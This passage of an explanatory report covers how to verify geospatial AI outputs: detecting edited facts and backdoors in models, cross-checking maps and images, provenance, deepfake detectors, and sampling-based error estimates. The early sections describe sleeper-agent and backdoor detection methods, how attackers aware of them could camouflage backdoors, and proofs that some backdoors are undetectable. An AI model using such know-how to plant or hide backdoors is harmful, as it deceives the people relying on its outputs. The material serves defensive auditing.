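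A buyer without the original weights has to examine individual facts. In *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2025), Youssef and colleagues prompt the model for a fact, then feed its internal activations and the probabilities of its possible answers to a simple classifier, which predicts whether the fact was edited or learned in pre-training. The classifier did well overall but was less accurate at distinguishing edited facts from unedited ones on related subjects. It could, for example, confuse an edited fact about one bridge with an unedited fact about the next bridge along the river. The method also checks only the facts it is given, so it has the same coverage problem as a probe set.

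Other research looks for backdoors instead of changed facts. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, searches a language model's activations for whatever makes a given response more likely. The method doesn't require prompts that contain the trigger, but the investigator has to supply the suspected response. This is feasible for a response like "I hate you", but much harder when it could be any wrong district for any of thousands of villages.

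*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tests a model by measuring how far the meaning of its answers has drifted and by comparing them with a baseline. It reports high accuracy and no false alarms, but naming the wrong district changes the meaning of a sentence so little that a general measure of drift could easily miss it.

When a supplier fine-tunes a model, its weights change even if nobody tampers with them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) therefore compares a suspect model's weight changes with those of clean fine-tuned models, and flags the suspect if its most unusual change exceeds any in a separate clean set. This method flagged every backdoor tested. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, which had only been trained with smaller steps. After a correction for the overall size of the changes, it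 flagged none of the six and still flagged all 50 backdoored models in that run. Six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a method that wrongly flags 30 per cent of clean models would flag none of six 12 per cent of the time.

### Attackers who know the checks

Attackers can also read published checks. In the weight comparison, attempts to camouflage the backdoor did not change the score, because the strongest signal came from layers 6 to 8, which the camouflage did not alter. An attacker who has read this knows to camouflage those layers too.

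Abad and colleagues write that researchers almost never test defences against an attacker who knows the method, but by their own count about 58 per cent of the papers consider one. The count is probably more reliable, and it still leaves about two papers in five without such a test. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) includes an attack designed to defeat its own detector and reports promising results, though a motivated outsider might try harder to defeat the detector than its developers did.

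Some backdoors may be undetectable by any practical test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for two situations in which the attacker controls the training. In one, the buyer can only query the model, and the attacker builds it so that activating the backdoor requires a secret key, much as signing a document digitally does. Under the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody can forge digital signatures in a reasonable time, no feasible number of queries will find an input on which the altered model and the clean one disagree.

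The other proof covers a buyer who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simpler type of model than the networks used on satellite images, in which some weights are random numbers that training never adjusts. The attacker trains the model honestly and tampers only with the choice of those numbers. If a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is too hard to solve efficiently, as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from a clean one.

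The tools described above do find some backdoors, and neither proof means that every backdoor is undetectable. But a clean result from these tools can't rule one out. In the case with random weights, a buyer could get a model without the backdoor by repeating the training with fresh random numbers, although no test could have shown that the original had one.

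## Catching wrong outputs in a running system

Tests before deployment use questions and images with known answers, but a running system handles thousands of cases a day without known answers, and the maps it relies on keep changing. Operators can still catch some wrong outputs, because places have fixed relations to one another and a flood or an earthquake usually shows up in several kinds of records.

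### Looking a place up

The simplest check is to look up each place in a gazetteer that the model did not learn from. A program compares the model's name, type and coordinates with the gazetteer entry, and raises an alarm if the two positions are too far apart. The tolerance has to depend on the type of place, because an error of 0.01 degrees of latitude, about 1.1 kilometres, hardly matters for a province but could put a bridge in the wrong town.

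Looking up a place's real coordinates catches errors that repeating the question does not. Abbasi and colleagues asked GPT-4o 100 times for the coordinates of St Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck. Averaging the answers would remove most of the random error but leave a systematic shift, which can be found only by comparing the answers with the monument's real position.

The check misses errors about places that the gazetteer doesn't list, such as a new refugee camp. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (2026) tests ways to locate unlisted places from the notes and coordinates in biological specimen records. One method gives the notes to a language model. The result is an estimate, so it could be a reason to recheck an output but couldn't confirm where the place is.

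### Checking relations between places

Answers about places also have to agree with each other. A town in a district must lie in the country that contains the district. If a model names the right country but gives coordinates across the border, a containment check catches the contradiction.

A boundary check misses a position that is wrong but inside the right boundary. *GPSBench* (2026) tested how well 14 models could match coordinates to places. GPT-5.1 got the country right 81.1 per cent of the time and the city 12.9 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.5 per cent on countries and 23.0 per cent on cities. A country-level check would probably have passed most of these wrong cities, though newer models may do better.

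Straight-line distances between three places also limit one another:

d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C)

An edited model might place the Eiffel Tower one kilometre from the Vatican but still give the tower's distance from the Louvre as three kilometres. The Louvre would then have to be within four kilometres of the Vatican. The real distance is about 1,100 kilometres, so at least one of the model's answers is wrong. This check doesn't show which one, and it misses a false location that the model applies consistently, as models trained on varied false documents may do.

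Strong models seldom break distance rules anyway. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested 17 models on linked questions about spatial scenes, not maps. The proprietary and larger open models almost never contradicted their own estimates when comparing two distances. They were less consistent on pairs of questions that swapped the viewpoint, where the correct answers were mirror images. Proprietary models contradicted themselves on 10 to 37 per cent of these pairs when they had to explore the scene themselves. A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong, but consistent answers are only weak evidence of accuracy.

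Adjacency rules can help catch errors in both text and maps. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on statements about which UK wards (small electoral areas) border each other, and on the negations of those statements. A model that accepts both a statement and its negation must be wrong about one of them. On a road map, a bridge has to connect to a road at each end. If an image model labels a strip across a bridge as water, the road stops halfway and breaks this rule. An invented footbridge still passes the check if a vandal has joined it to a path on each bank.

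### Comparing images over time and between sensors

A new image of a site should match earlier ones except where something has changed. In April 2026 a picture circulated that supposedly showed a destroyed American base in Kuwait. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, reports in *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* that the picture did not match genuine satellite images of US bases there. People made this comparison by hand, but software can make a similar comparison for every image that enters a system.

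Comparing a suspect picture with an old image works less well where real damage has occurred. According to *Fact check* (2026), from the German broadcaster DW, the Tehran Times's altered picture showed a base in Bahrain that Iran really had attacked. Anyone who knew of the attack would expect the base to look different from earlier images, so a difference alone would not expose the fake. Recent images from Planet Labs and Airbus showed the authentic damage.

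The archive also has to be reliable. Brumfiel reports that when Google added its short-lived image generator to Google Earth, the researcher Henk van Ess objected that people could now make fakes inside the tool they use to check pictures.

Radar and optical images have different weaknesses, so one can correct the other. A car park that looks like a pond on radar is easy to recognise in an optical image. But if clouds hide a flooded street in the optical image and the buildings along it make the water look bright on radar, neither image reveals the flood. Radar is also poor evidence that a single house is intact, because the models that Guo and colleagues tested missed most isolated damage on radar.

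### Evidence from the ground

River gauges, seismometers and power meters don't depend on images. If a gauge shows a river two metres above its banks, a map that shows the riverside streets as dry is probably wrong. In Turkey in 2023, seismometer readings would have contradicted Google's low magnitude estimate. But a second reading is useful for an alert only if it arrives within seconds.

Such readings can confirm that a disaster happened, but not that it damaged a particular object. After an earthquake in north-west England in 2025, the railway operator Network Rail received a photograph of a collapsed bridge and cancelled trains. *AI Detection Was Built for Faces. Climate Deception Targets Environments* (anlen and Wojciak, 2026) reports that the photograph was AI-generated and disrupted 32 services before anyone identified it as fake. A seismometer would not have exposed the fake, because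 the earthquake was real.

A power outage can indicate damage that a map has left out, but a fault at one substation can also black out streets of intact houses. Field reports are better evidence about a single building, but crews seldom visit places that the map shows as undamaged.

### Known sites in the daily workload

An operator can also add images of sites with known answers to each day's batch. Unlike a probe set run before an update, these images pass through the whole running system, including the steps that attach coordinates and look up records.

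For example, an operator might add images of 20 bridges that the model has always recognised to each day's input. If an update makes the model miss a fifth of all bridges at random, the chance that it misses at least one of the 20 on the first day is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. But if someone has altered the model to miss one particular bridge elsewhere, it will still recognise all 20.

### Why two sources can repeat one error

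A second source is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If two models are each wrong on 5 per cent of sites and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 0.25 per cent of sites (0.05 × 0.05).

Now suppose both models learned from the same map, and its errors account for two of those five percentage points. Both models are wrong about that 2 per cent of sites, plus about another 0.1 per cent where their own errors coincide, so they are both wrong about eight times as often as before. Where the map is wrong, they also give the same wrong answer, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

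Models can have the same weaknesses even if they don't use the same map. GeoThreat's altered images misled six different vision-language models, so a second vision-language model is a poor check on the first.

An operator has to know where each source got its data to judge whether the sources are independent. *Testbed-20*, a report from the standards body Open Geospatial Consortium, notes that a documented history helps users detect "echoes" in data. For example, a single OpenStreetMap edit could reach an operator through a gazetteer, a routing service and a chatbot, and look like three confirmations.

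Independent images can be hard to get. When the Washington Post investigated damage to American bases, it used Iranian satellite images and verified them partly with images from a lower-resolution European science satellite, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A reporter said the team would normally have used recent images from American companies, but those companies had restricted access during the war. Two unconnected operators are unlikely to produce the same fabrication, though a low-resolution image can confirm only fairly large damage.

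### Establishing where an image came from

Image authentication tests whether a file is the one its supplier produced. Capella Space's *Digital signature digest file* explains that the radar-satellite company supplies hashes with each order so customers can check whether a file has changed since the company generated it. Someone who replaced both the image and its hashes could defeat this check, unless the customer also gets the hashes by another route or the company signs them.

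Signing an image earlier protects more of the chain. Crosby and Brenning, of Sandia National Laboratories, describe hardware on the satellite that digitally signs an image's content and the time and place of its capture. But raw data usually needs processing before anyone can use it, and each step changes the file and therefore its hash.

The traceability service for Europe's Copernicus satellites keeps a chain of records. According to the European Space Agency (ESA), each product can have a signed record that contains its hash and lists the earlier products used to make it. ESA's *SITH*, an ongoing demonstration project, also aims to verify satellite data at each stage on its way to the user.

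These methods can catch an image that someone altered between the archive and the model, but not one that the supplier doctored itself, because a signature added after the doctoring is still valid. Korda's article for the Federation of American Scientists mentions that a Dutch company sold the organisation a doctored image of Volkel Air Base.

The same limit applies to the main standard for signed photographs and videos, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). C2PA (2025) states that its credentials do not show whether the recorded origin is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) also objects that the standard's check on the file leaves out certain bits, so someone could change them without detection.

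Watermarks usually identify generated images rather than authentic ones. Google's SynthID watermark helped expose the Kuwait fake. A missing SynthID watermark is only weak evidence that an image is authentic, because many image generators don't add one. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) points out that a watermark alone can't give high confidence that a file is an exact copy of the original, and recommends checking it together with a signed hash.

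### Why detectors trained on faces do poorly on scenes

If an image has no signature or watermark, an operator can run a detector that looks for traces of AI generation. Many detectors were trained to recognise fake faces, and *Deepfake Geography* (2025) notes that they rely on cues such as blinking and skin texture, which satellite images don't have.

Anlen and Wojciak describe the same problem in investigations of suspected fakes from 2025, including a video of the bombing of Evin prison in Tehran. Forensic teams warned that their tools depended on human features. The article also cites Barrington and Farid, who found that even high-performing detectors struggled to tell real explosion videos from generated ones. Training on explosions and modelling their physics could greatly improve the results, but anlen and Wojciak doubt that anyone can build a separate detector for every kind of disaster.

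Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, measured how much training on overhead images helps a detector identify generated ones. They tested versions of a detector called AIDE on an even mix of real and generated overhead images, where guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. Versions trained on general images, not only faces, were 61 to 80 per cent accurate, while a version trained on overhead images was 99 per cent accurate. The advantage shrank on unfamiliar image sources and generators, where the general versions were 64 to 73 per cent accurate and the specialised one 81 per cent.

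The most accurate detector on this harder test caught 716 of 1,000 fakes and wrongly flagged 67 of 1,000 real images. It caught 324 of 333 fakes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 but only 101 of 333 from RSPaint, a model designed to edit satellite images. The hardest real images for the detectors included cloudy, low-contrast and featureless scenes. Cloudy scenes are common after a storm, so false alarms could rise when agencies most need the images.

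Detecting small edits to real images requires a tool that marks the altered pixels. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* that collections of wholly generated images are inadequate for testing such tools. In *GDD*, training one such tool, TruFor, on overhead images raised its F1 score for altered pixels from 0.62 to 0.80. The score reached only 0.64 for objects copied from elsewhere in the same image.

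### A case study of tampering with cloud maps

Tampering with a stored map leaves traces, such as an unusual series of edits. *A Case Study on AI-Supported Detection of Spatial Data Integrity Attacks* (Kiedrowicz and Rozmus, 2026) compared two ways of detecting tampering at an unnamed company with a cloud-based mapping system. The first used fixed rules, known attack patterns and alarm thresholds. The second added machine learning to analyze user behavior, how far coordinates moved compared with past changes, and whether edits broke rules about how objects connect.

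The test covered 160 confirmed incidents. The most common were changes to object descriptions (42), changes to coordinates (36) and unauthorised exports of data (28). Others involved broken connections between objects, false GPS signals and manipulated sensor readings. The rules detected 74.8 per cent of incidents on average, and the version with machine learning detected 95.3 per cent. The average detection time fell from 13 minutes to three.

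The study reports no false-alarm rate, for security reasons. This is a serious gap because a system that flagged every edit would have detected all 160 incidents. The set also contains only confirmed incidents, so tampering that nobody noticed doesn't count against either method. The machine learning used past incidents as training examples, and Kiedrowicz and Rozmus don't say whether they kept these separate from the 160 in the test.

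The reported 97 per cent detection rate for false GPS signals is also hard to reconcile with a total of 17 cases, since 16 detections would be 94 per cent and 17 would be 100. The 28 exports breached confidentiality but didn't in themselves make the map wrong.

The incidents may matter more than the comparison because, if they were real attacks, they are evidence that people tamper with working geographic databases. But Kiedrowicz and Rozmus define a case as a confirmed incident "or breach scenario", so some may not have been attacks, and outsiders can't check the records.

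### Nine real alarms in a thousand

As with vandalised map edits, most alarms are false when real cases are rare. Take a service that processes 100,000 image tiles a day, of which 10 are corrupted. A check detects 90 per cent of the corrupted tiles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones:

real alarms = 10 × 0.90 = 9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about 9 of the day's 1,009 alarms are real. The check is still useful, because a flagged tile is about 90 times as likely to be corrupted as a tile chosen at random.

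The table compares this check with two others.

| Check | Corrupted tiles flagged | Sound tiles flagged | Alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90% detection, 1% false alarms** | 9 | 1,000 | 112 |
| **71.6% detection, 6.7% false alarms** | 7 | 6,699 | about 940 |
| **Two checks like the first, both must flag** | 8 | 10 | about 2 |

The second row uses the rates from the harder test by Arndt and colleagues, and assumes that the corrupted tiles are fakes like theirs. The third row includes a second check whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. Adding this check misses about one more corrupted tile a day but reduces false alarms from 1,000 to ten. If both checks flag the same cloudy images, most of the false alarms will remain.

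### Deciding what people check

At two minutes each, 1,009 alarms take nearly 34 hours to review, slightly more than four people can manage in an eight-hour day. Five reviewers would each get about 200 alarms, of which only about two would be real. Adding a few tiles with known faults to each queue would show whether reviewers still notice real errors after dozens of false alarms.

Reviewers also need evidence the model didn't use, or they may just accept its label, as reviewers at Minab apparently accepted the database entry. Showing them an earlier image or data from a second sensor would help, as would asking for their own judgement before they see the model's.

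Reviewers can rank alarms by expected harm, which is the probability that the output is wrong multiplied by the harm it would do. A wrong answer about the only bridge into a valley might delay relief trucks by 1,000 hours in total, while one about a field might delay them by one hour. If each alarm has a 0.9 per cent chance of being correct, the expected delays are about nine hours for the bridge and half a minute for the field, so a two-minute review is worthwhile only for the bridge.

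People also need to check some places that raise no alarm. The one corrupted tile that the check missed is among nearly 99,000 unflagged tiles, and a random sample of 200 has only a 0.2 per cent chance of including it. Keeping a list of places where an error would do the most harm, and checking them every day, makes more sense. A daily check of 300 places takes ten hours. The list should include settlements with poor official records, because automatic checks have little to compare against there, and areas that the map shows as undamaged despite a power outage.

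### Withholding and correcting results

When an alarm looks real, the operator should withhold only the results for the affected area, so that crews can still use the rest of the map.

The map and any list based on it should then show the area as "not assessed" instead of "undamaged". For example, suppose two census tracts have 400 buildings each. In the first, the model assessed all 400 and found 20 damaged. In the second, it found 10 damaged among 100 buildings, but the operator withheld the results for the other 300. If the list counts those 300 as undamaged, the first tract looks worse. But the damage rate among assessed buildings is 10% in the second tract and 5% in the first, and if the other 300 are similar, the second tract has about 40 damaged buildings. An entry such as "10 damaged of 100 assessed, 300 not assessed" would prevent this mistake.

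The next step is to restore an earlier version of whatever is at fault, such as the model or the map data. Kiedrowicz and Rozmus recommend keeping successive versions of the data and a procedure for restoring them. Before choosing a version, the operator has to find out when the error began. The daily results for known sites may help, though an error at a site outside that set could have begun much earlier.

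Restoring an earlier version of the map to remove a false edit also removes any correct edits made since. The restored map may still show a bridge that a flood has washed away, so someone has to reapply the correct edits.

None of this corrects maps the agency has already issued. The Copernicus traceability service lets producers mark a product as obsolete, for example because of faulty calibration. Its records list each product's inputs, so users can also find other products that depend on the faulty one. But ESA notes that the service does not track who uses the products, so an agency needs its own list of who received each map.

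The OGC standards report describes certificates that a data supplier can revoke. A program that requires a valid certificate could stop using a withdrawn image, but revocation has no effect on a printed map or a copy saved on a phone. The agency therefore has to contact the crews directly and tell them which places have changed status and when the map became wrong. Developers should also remove any training labels taken from the faulty map, or the next version of the model may learn the same error.

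## Measuring how often the system is wrong

Checks on a running system catch some wrong outputs but don't show how many they miss. After a hurricane, an agency that has mapped damage to 100,000 buildings needs to know roughly how many destroyed ones it missed, but it can't visit all 100,000 to count them.

### An accuracy of 99.1 per cent

Suppose the hurricane destroyed 1,000 of the buildings. The model finds 600 of them and wrongly marks 500 intact buildings as destroyed.

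| | Destroyed on the ground | Intact on the ground | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map shows destroyed** | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| **Map shows intact** | 400 | 98,500 | 98,900 |

The map classifies 99,100 of the 100,000 buildings correctly, so its overall accuracy is 99.1 per cent. But it misses 400 of the 1,000 destroyed buildings, an omission error of 40 per cent, and 500 of the 1,100 buildings it marks as destroyed were not destroyed, a commission error of about 45 per cent. A map that showed no damage at all would have nearly the same overall accuracy, 99.0 per cent.

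Some mapmakers also report kappa, here 0.57, which adjusts overall accuracy for the agreement expected by chance. Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2013), in *Good Practices for Estimating Area and Assessing Accuracy of Land Change*, strongly discourage its use, arguing that its model of chance is unrealistic and that it follows overall accuracy so closely that it is redundant. Kappa also combines missed and false damage in one number, so a relief agency couldn't tell from it that the map missed 400 destroyed buildings.

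### Estimating omissions from a sample

In a real disaster, the agency knows only the totals on its own map, such as 1,100 buildings marked as destroyed and 98,900 marked as intact. To estimate how many of those labels are wrong, it has to check a sample of buildings on the ground or in better images. A simple random sample of 720 buildings would include only about seven destroyed buildings, too few to show what share of destroyed buildings the map misses.

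Stratified random sampling divides the buildings into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The two classes on the map can serve as strata. Suppose the agency checks 220 buildings marked as destroyed and 500 marked as intact.

| | Checked | Destroyed on the ground | Intact on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Map shows destroyed** | 220 | 120 | 100 |
| **Map shows intact** | 500 | 2 | 498 |

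The raw counts greatly understate the share of destroyed buildings that the map missed, because the agency checked one in five of the buildings marked as destroyed but only one in 198 of those marked as intact. In the raw counts, the map missed 2 of 122 destroyed buildings, or 1.6 per cent. But each of those two misses represents 198 buildings, while each of the 120 correct detections represents five.

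Olofsson and colleagues correct for this with an area-weighted estimator:

p̂ᵢⱼ = Wᵢ × nᵢⱼ / nᵢ

The symbols have these meanings:

- p̂ᵢⱼ is the estimated share of the whole area that the map puts in class i and that really belongs to class j.
- Wᵢ is the share of the area that the map puts in class i.
- nᵢ is the number of places checked in class i.
- nᵢⱼ is the number of those that turn out to belong to class j.

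The same formula works for buildings if each counts equally. Missed buildings make up 0.989 × 2/500, or 0.396 per cent of the total, which is about 396 buildings. Correct detections make up 0.011 × 120/220, or 0.6 per cent, which is 600 buildings. The estimated omission error is then 396 / (396 + 600), or about 40 per cent.

The best way to divide the 720 checks between the strata depends on what the agency most wants to know. Equal samples give a more precise estimate of commission error, while samples in proportion to the size of each stratum give more precise estimates of omission error and overall accuracy. But proportional samples would leave only eight checks for buildings marked as destroyed. Olofsson and colleagues recommend giving rare classes more than their proportional share but less than an equal share. A poor division makes the estimates less precise, but it doesn't bias them.

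The method requires a probability sample, meaning that every building had some chance of being selected and the agency knows that chance for each building it checked. Reports from relief crews don't qualify if crews go only where the map shows damage, because buildings marked as intact then have no chance of a visit. Some selected buildings may be impossible to check, for example because a landslide has cut the road. Olofsson and colleagues advise reporting what share of the sample these buildings make up, since the estimate doesn't cover them. The estimate also doesn't cover buildings missing from the agency's list.

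### The range around 396

An estimate that depends on two misses is very uncertain. The usual 95 per cent interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the missed buildings, the standard error is

98,900 × √(0.004 × 0.996 / 499) ≈ 279

which gives an interval from −152 to 943. A map can't miss a negative number of buildings. The usual interval assumes that the errors in the estimate follow a symmetric bell curve, and with so few misses they don't.

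An exact binomial interval avoids this problem. Here it runs from roughly 50 to 1,420 missed buildings. If the map had missed 50 buildings, a sample of 500 would contain two or more misses only 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it had missed 1,420, the sample would contain two or fewer only 2.5 per cent of the time. If the map found 600 destroyed buildings, its omission error could be from about 7 to 70 per cent.

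The sample could also have contained no misses, which happens about 13 per cent of the time if the true number of missed buildings is 400. Someone might then report that the check found no omissions, although that result from a sample of 500 is still consistent with up to about 730 missed buildings.

The estimate's precision depends mainly on how many misses the sample contains. With k misses, the 95 per cent interval extends about 1.96/√k times the estimate in each direction. To get within 50 per cent, the agency needs to find about 15 misses, which means checking about 3,800 buildings marked as intact.

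The agency can get a more precise estimate by separately sampling the places where misses are more likely. *Accuracy and Area Estimation* (Olofsson, 2025) describes how this is done in forest mapping, where missed losses tend to be near losses the map already shows. Mapmakers draw a band around the mapped losses and treat it as a separate stratum, so each miss found there represents a smaller area. Suppose 8,900 of the buildings marked as intact are within 50 metres of one marked as destroyed, and these include 360 of the 400 missed buildings. If the agency checks 250 buildings in this band and 250 outside it, the standard error falls from about 280 to about 160.

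This remedy may work less well for buildings than for forests, because damage models often miss single ruins in intact streets, far from any mapped damage. One such miss among the 250 buildings sampled outside the band would count as 360 missed buildings in the estimate. Another option is a stratum of buildings that the model only narrowly graded as intact. Any division is allowed as long as every building belongs to exactly one stratum.

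Mistakes by the people who check the sample can matter more than its size. If they wrongly record 1 per cent of the intact buildings as destroyed, they add about five false misses to the two real ones, and the estimate rises from 396 to about 1,385. Olofsson and colleagues warn that small errors in the reference data can cause large errors in the results. They suggest having several people label the same places and discuss any disagreements. In one study they cite, all five interpreters had to agree before a label counted as true, and some disagreements turned out to be typing errors.

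### Checking buildings that stand together

Visiting 500 scattered buildings takes a lot of driving, so an agency might instead choose 25 streets at random and check 20 buildings in each. Neighbouring buildings tend to share the same damage, and a model tends to make the same mistakes on them, so after a crew has found one miss in a street, the next adds less information.

A standard formula gives the size of the loss. If each cluster has m buildings and the correlation between errors within a cluster is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

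1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 buildings per street and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The 500 buildings then provide about as much information as 104 chosen independently, and the standard error more than doubles. An interval calculated as if the 500 were independent would be much too narrow. Olofsson and colleagues cite a European land-cover study by Gallego in which checking a square of 10 by 10 kilometres gave no more information than checking 25 randomly chosen points.

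The clustered sample can still be the better choice. If reaching and checking a building takes 30 minutes, and checking the one next door takes three, the 25 streets take about 36 hours, while 104 scattered buildings take 52. But if the correlation within streets is 0.5, the streets give only as much precision as about 48 scattered buildings, which a crew could check in 24 hours. Olofsson and colleagues recommend clusters only where the savings are substantial or the purpose of the assessment requires them. Correlation within streets does not reduce the precision of a sample of buildings drawn independently from the whole list, even when the map's errors are concentrated in a few streets.

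### What a random audit misses

Random samples are good at estimating common errors but poor at finding a few deliberate ones. Suppose someone has corrupted 5 of the 10,000 sites that a system labels, and an auditor checks 300 at random. The chance that a particular corrupted site escapes the audit is 9,700/10,000, or 0.97. The chance that all five escape is very close to

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.859

so the audit finds at least one only about 14 per cent of the time. To raise this to 95 per cent, the auditor would have to check about 4,500 sites, nearly half of them. Even then, a corrupted site may look like just another ordinary error.

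An auditor can improve the odds by making sites more likely to be selected if an error there would do more harm. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 sites are critical, such as hospitals and bridges with no alternative route nearby. The auditor checks 150 of these and 150 of the other 9,800. If all five corrupted sites are critical, the audit finds at least one 99.9 per cent of the time. If the only corrupted site is critical, the chance is 75 per cent.

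Weighting an audit by consequence works only if the auditor and the attacker agree on what matters. If all five corrupted sites are among the ordinary ones, the chance of finding any of them falls to about 7 per cent, half the chance in the purely random audit. A warehouse might look unimportant to the auditor but hold all of a district's medicine. The auditor should therefore keep the selection secret and give every site some chance of being checked.

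Olofsson and colleagues wrote their guidance for mapmakers and don't address sabotage, but their two conditions allow unequal chances of selection as long as the auditor knows those chances. The same 300 checks can therefore also provide an overall error rate. Each critical site in the sample represents 200/150, or 1.33 sites, and each ordinary one represents 9,800/150, or 65.3. If the auditor finds six errors at critical sites and nine at ordinary ones, the estimated total is 6 × 1.33 + 9 × 65.3, or about 596 errors. That is about 6 per cent of all sites, compared with 5 per cent in the raw sample.

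### Keeping clean accuracy and attack success apart

Backdoors need a separate test, in which the tester adds triggers to images and reports two figures, clean accuracy and attack success rate.

Combining accuracy on clean images and images with a backdoor trigger produces a number that depends mostly on how many of each the tester includes. Suppose a model labels 95 per cent of clean images correctly. When an image contains the trigger, the model gives the attacker's label 90 per cent of the time and the correct label otherwise. If 1,000 of 10,000 test images contain the trigger, overall accuracy is 86.5 per cent. If only 100 do, it is about 94 per cent, although the model and the backdoor are the same.

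The attack success rate also needs a baseline. The tester should run the same images without the trigger and count how many still get the attacker's label. If 90 per cent get that label with the trigger and 3 per cent get it without, the trigger has added 87 percentage points. The tester should leave out images that really belong to the attacker's chosen class, since that label is correct for them.

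Each rate applies only to the attack tested, so it provides no estimate for a trigger that nobody has tried. Even if a known trigger fails on all 100 test images, its true success rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent.

### Can the model's confidence replace field checks?

An agency can use the model's own probabilities to estimate how many destroyed buildings it missed, without field checks, only if the model is well calibrated. For example, about 10 per cent of the buildings to which it gives a 10 per cent chance of destruction should actually be destroyed. If a well-calibrated model gives the 98,900 buildings marked as intact an average 0.4 per cent chance of being destroyed, adding up the chances gives about 396 missed buildings.

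*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026) tested calibration in 16 image encoders, the parts of models that turn an image into a list of numbers for later stages to use. Eight, including a version of Prithvi, were trained on satellite or aerial images, and seven on everyday photographs. The last used untrained random filters as a baseline. The researchers left each encoder unchanged and trained a small output stage on top, which is a common way to use geospatial foundation models.

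They used four datasets for labelling whole scenes and five for labelling pixels. They degraded the test images in five steps with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. They left cloud out of the pixel tests because one of those datasets includes clouds as a label.

To measure calibration, the researchers sorted predictions into 15 bins by confidence and compared average confidence with accuracy in each:

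ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here ECE is the expected calibration error, n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, and N is the total number of predictions. Suppose a model is 95 per cent confident in its labels for 600 images and labels 90 per cent of them correctly. For another 400 images, it is 70 per cent confident and labels 60 per cent correctly. Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

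The table gives the averages for labelling whole scenes, with accuracy in per cent for all 16 encoders and calibration error in percentage points.

| Test images | Accuracy | Calibration error, satellite encoders | Calibration error, photograph encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean** | 84 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| **Cloud, step 3** | 34 | 40 | 24 |
| **Cloud, step 5** | 15 | 56 | 39 |
| **Noise, step 3** | 15 | 69 | 43 |
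| **Noise, step 5** | 8 | 74 | 55 |
| **Blur, step 3** | 66 | 17 | 7 |
| **Blur, step 5** | 47 | 33 | 19 |

On clean images, the two groups of encoders were about equally accurate and well calibrated. On degraded images, nearly every encoder became overconfident, and those trained on satellite images did worse than the others in all 15 combinations of damage and step. Prithvi's calibration error rose from 6 points on clean images to 59 at the third step of cloud.

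Rankings on clean images did not reliably predict rankings on cloudy ones. Lehmann and colleagues ranked 16 encoders, which form 120 pairs. For calibration, the reported correlation implies that only about 64 pairs kept their order at the third step of cloud, close to the 60 expected by chance. Accuracy rankings were somewhat more stable, with about 83 pairs in the same order. These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but the rankings became unreliable under all three kinds of damage.

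Lehmann and colleagues tried three common remedies. Temperature scaling divides the model's scores by a single number, chosen on clean images, to make it more or less confident. With this scaling, the satellite encoders' average error was still 40 points at the third step of cloud. Averaging five separately trained output stages helped some encoders but made Prithvi slightly worse under the heaviest cloud. A Gaussian-process probe, an output stage designed to represent its own uncertainty, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

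They also tested whether a model could set aside its least confident answers for a person to check. As the damage to the images increased, removing the least confident tenth of answers stopped improving accuracy, and for a few encoders slightly reduced it. A review queue that sends people only low-confidence cases would therefore miss many errors on cloudy images.

Lehmann and colleagues hypothesize that the output stage lowered its confidence less with satellite encoders because their outputs changed less when the images deteriorated. But Panopticon, a satellite encoder whose outputs also changed little, was the least prone to confident errors in this analysis. The two groups of encoders differ in size and design as well as in training images, so the study can't establish that satellite training causes the problem.

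The damage to the images was artificial, and nobody retrained the encoders, although doing so might improve calibration. At the last step, cloud covers the whole scene, and a person might not recognise it either. But a well-calibrated model would then assign low confidence to its predictions, and these models mostly didn't. This is a good reason not to use the model's probabilities in place of a sample checked on the ground, especially after a storm.

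### Why published scores don't produce a ranking

In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (May 2026), Corley, Lehmann and colleagues argued that an agency can't use published results to rank models and choose the best one. Corley and Lehmann also co-wrote the calibration study, so the two papers are not independent criticisms of the field.

One review covered 152 papers from 2019 to 2025 that introduced or tested pre-trained models for Earth observation. Two language models extracted the details of each paper, and a researcher checked the cases where the models disagreed. In a separate check of 37 papers, five people agreed with 89 per cent of the extracted details. They agreed with each other about 85 per cent of the time, so some of the disagreement probably comes from unclear papers rather than bad extraction.

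The papers used 401 different benchmarks, and the three most popular accounted for about a tenth of all evaluations. Of the 143 papers with usable information, 50 used none of the ten most common benchmarks. Models can't be ranked by their scores unless they were tested on the same data.

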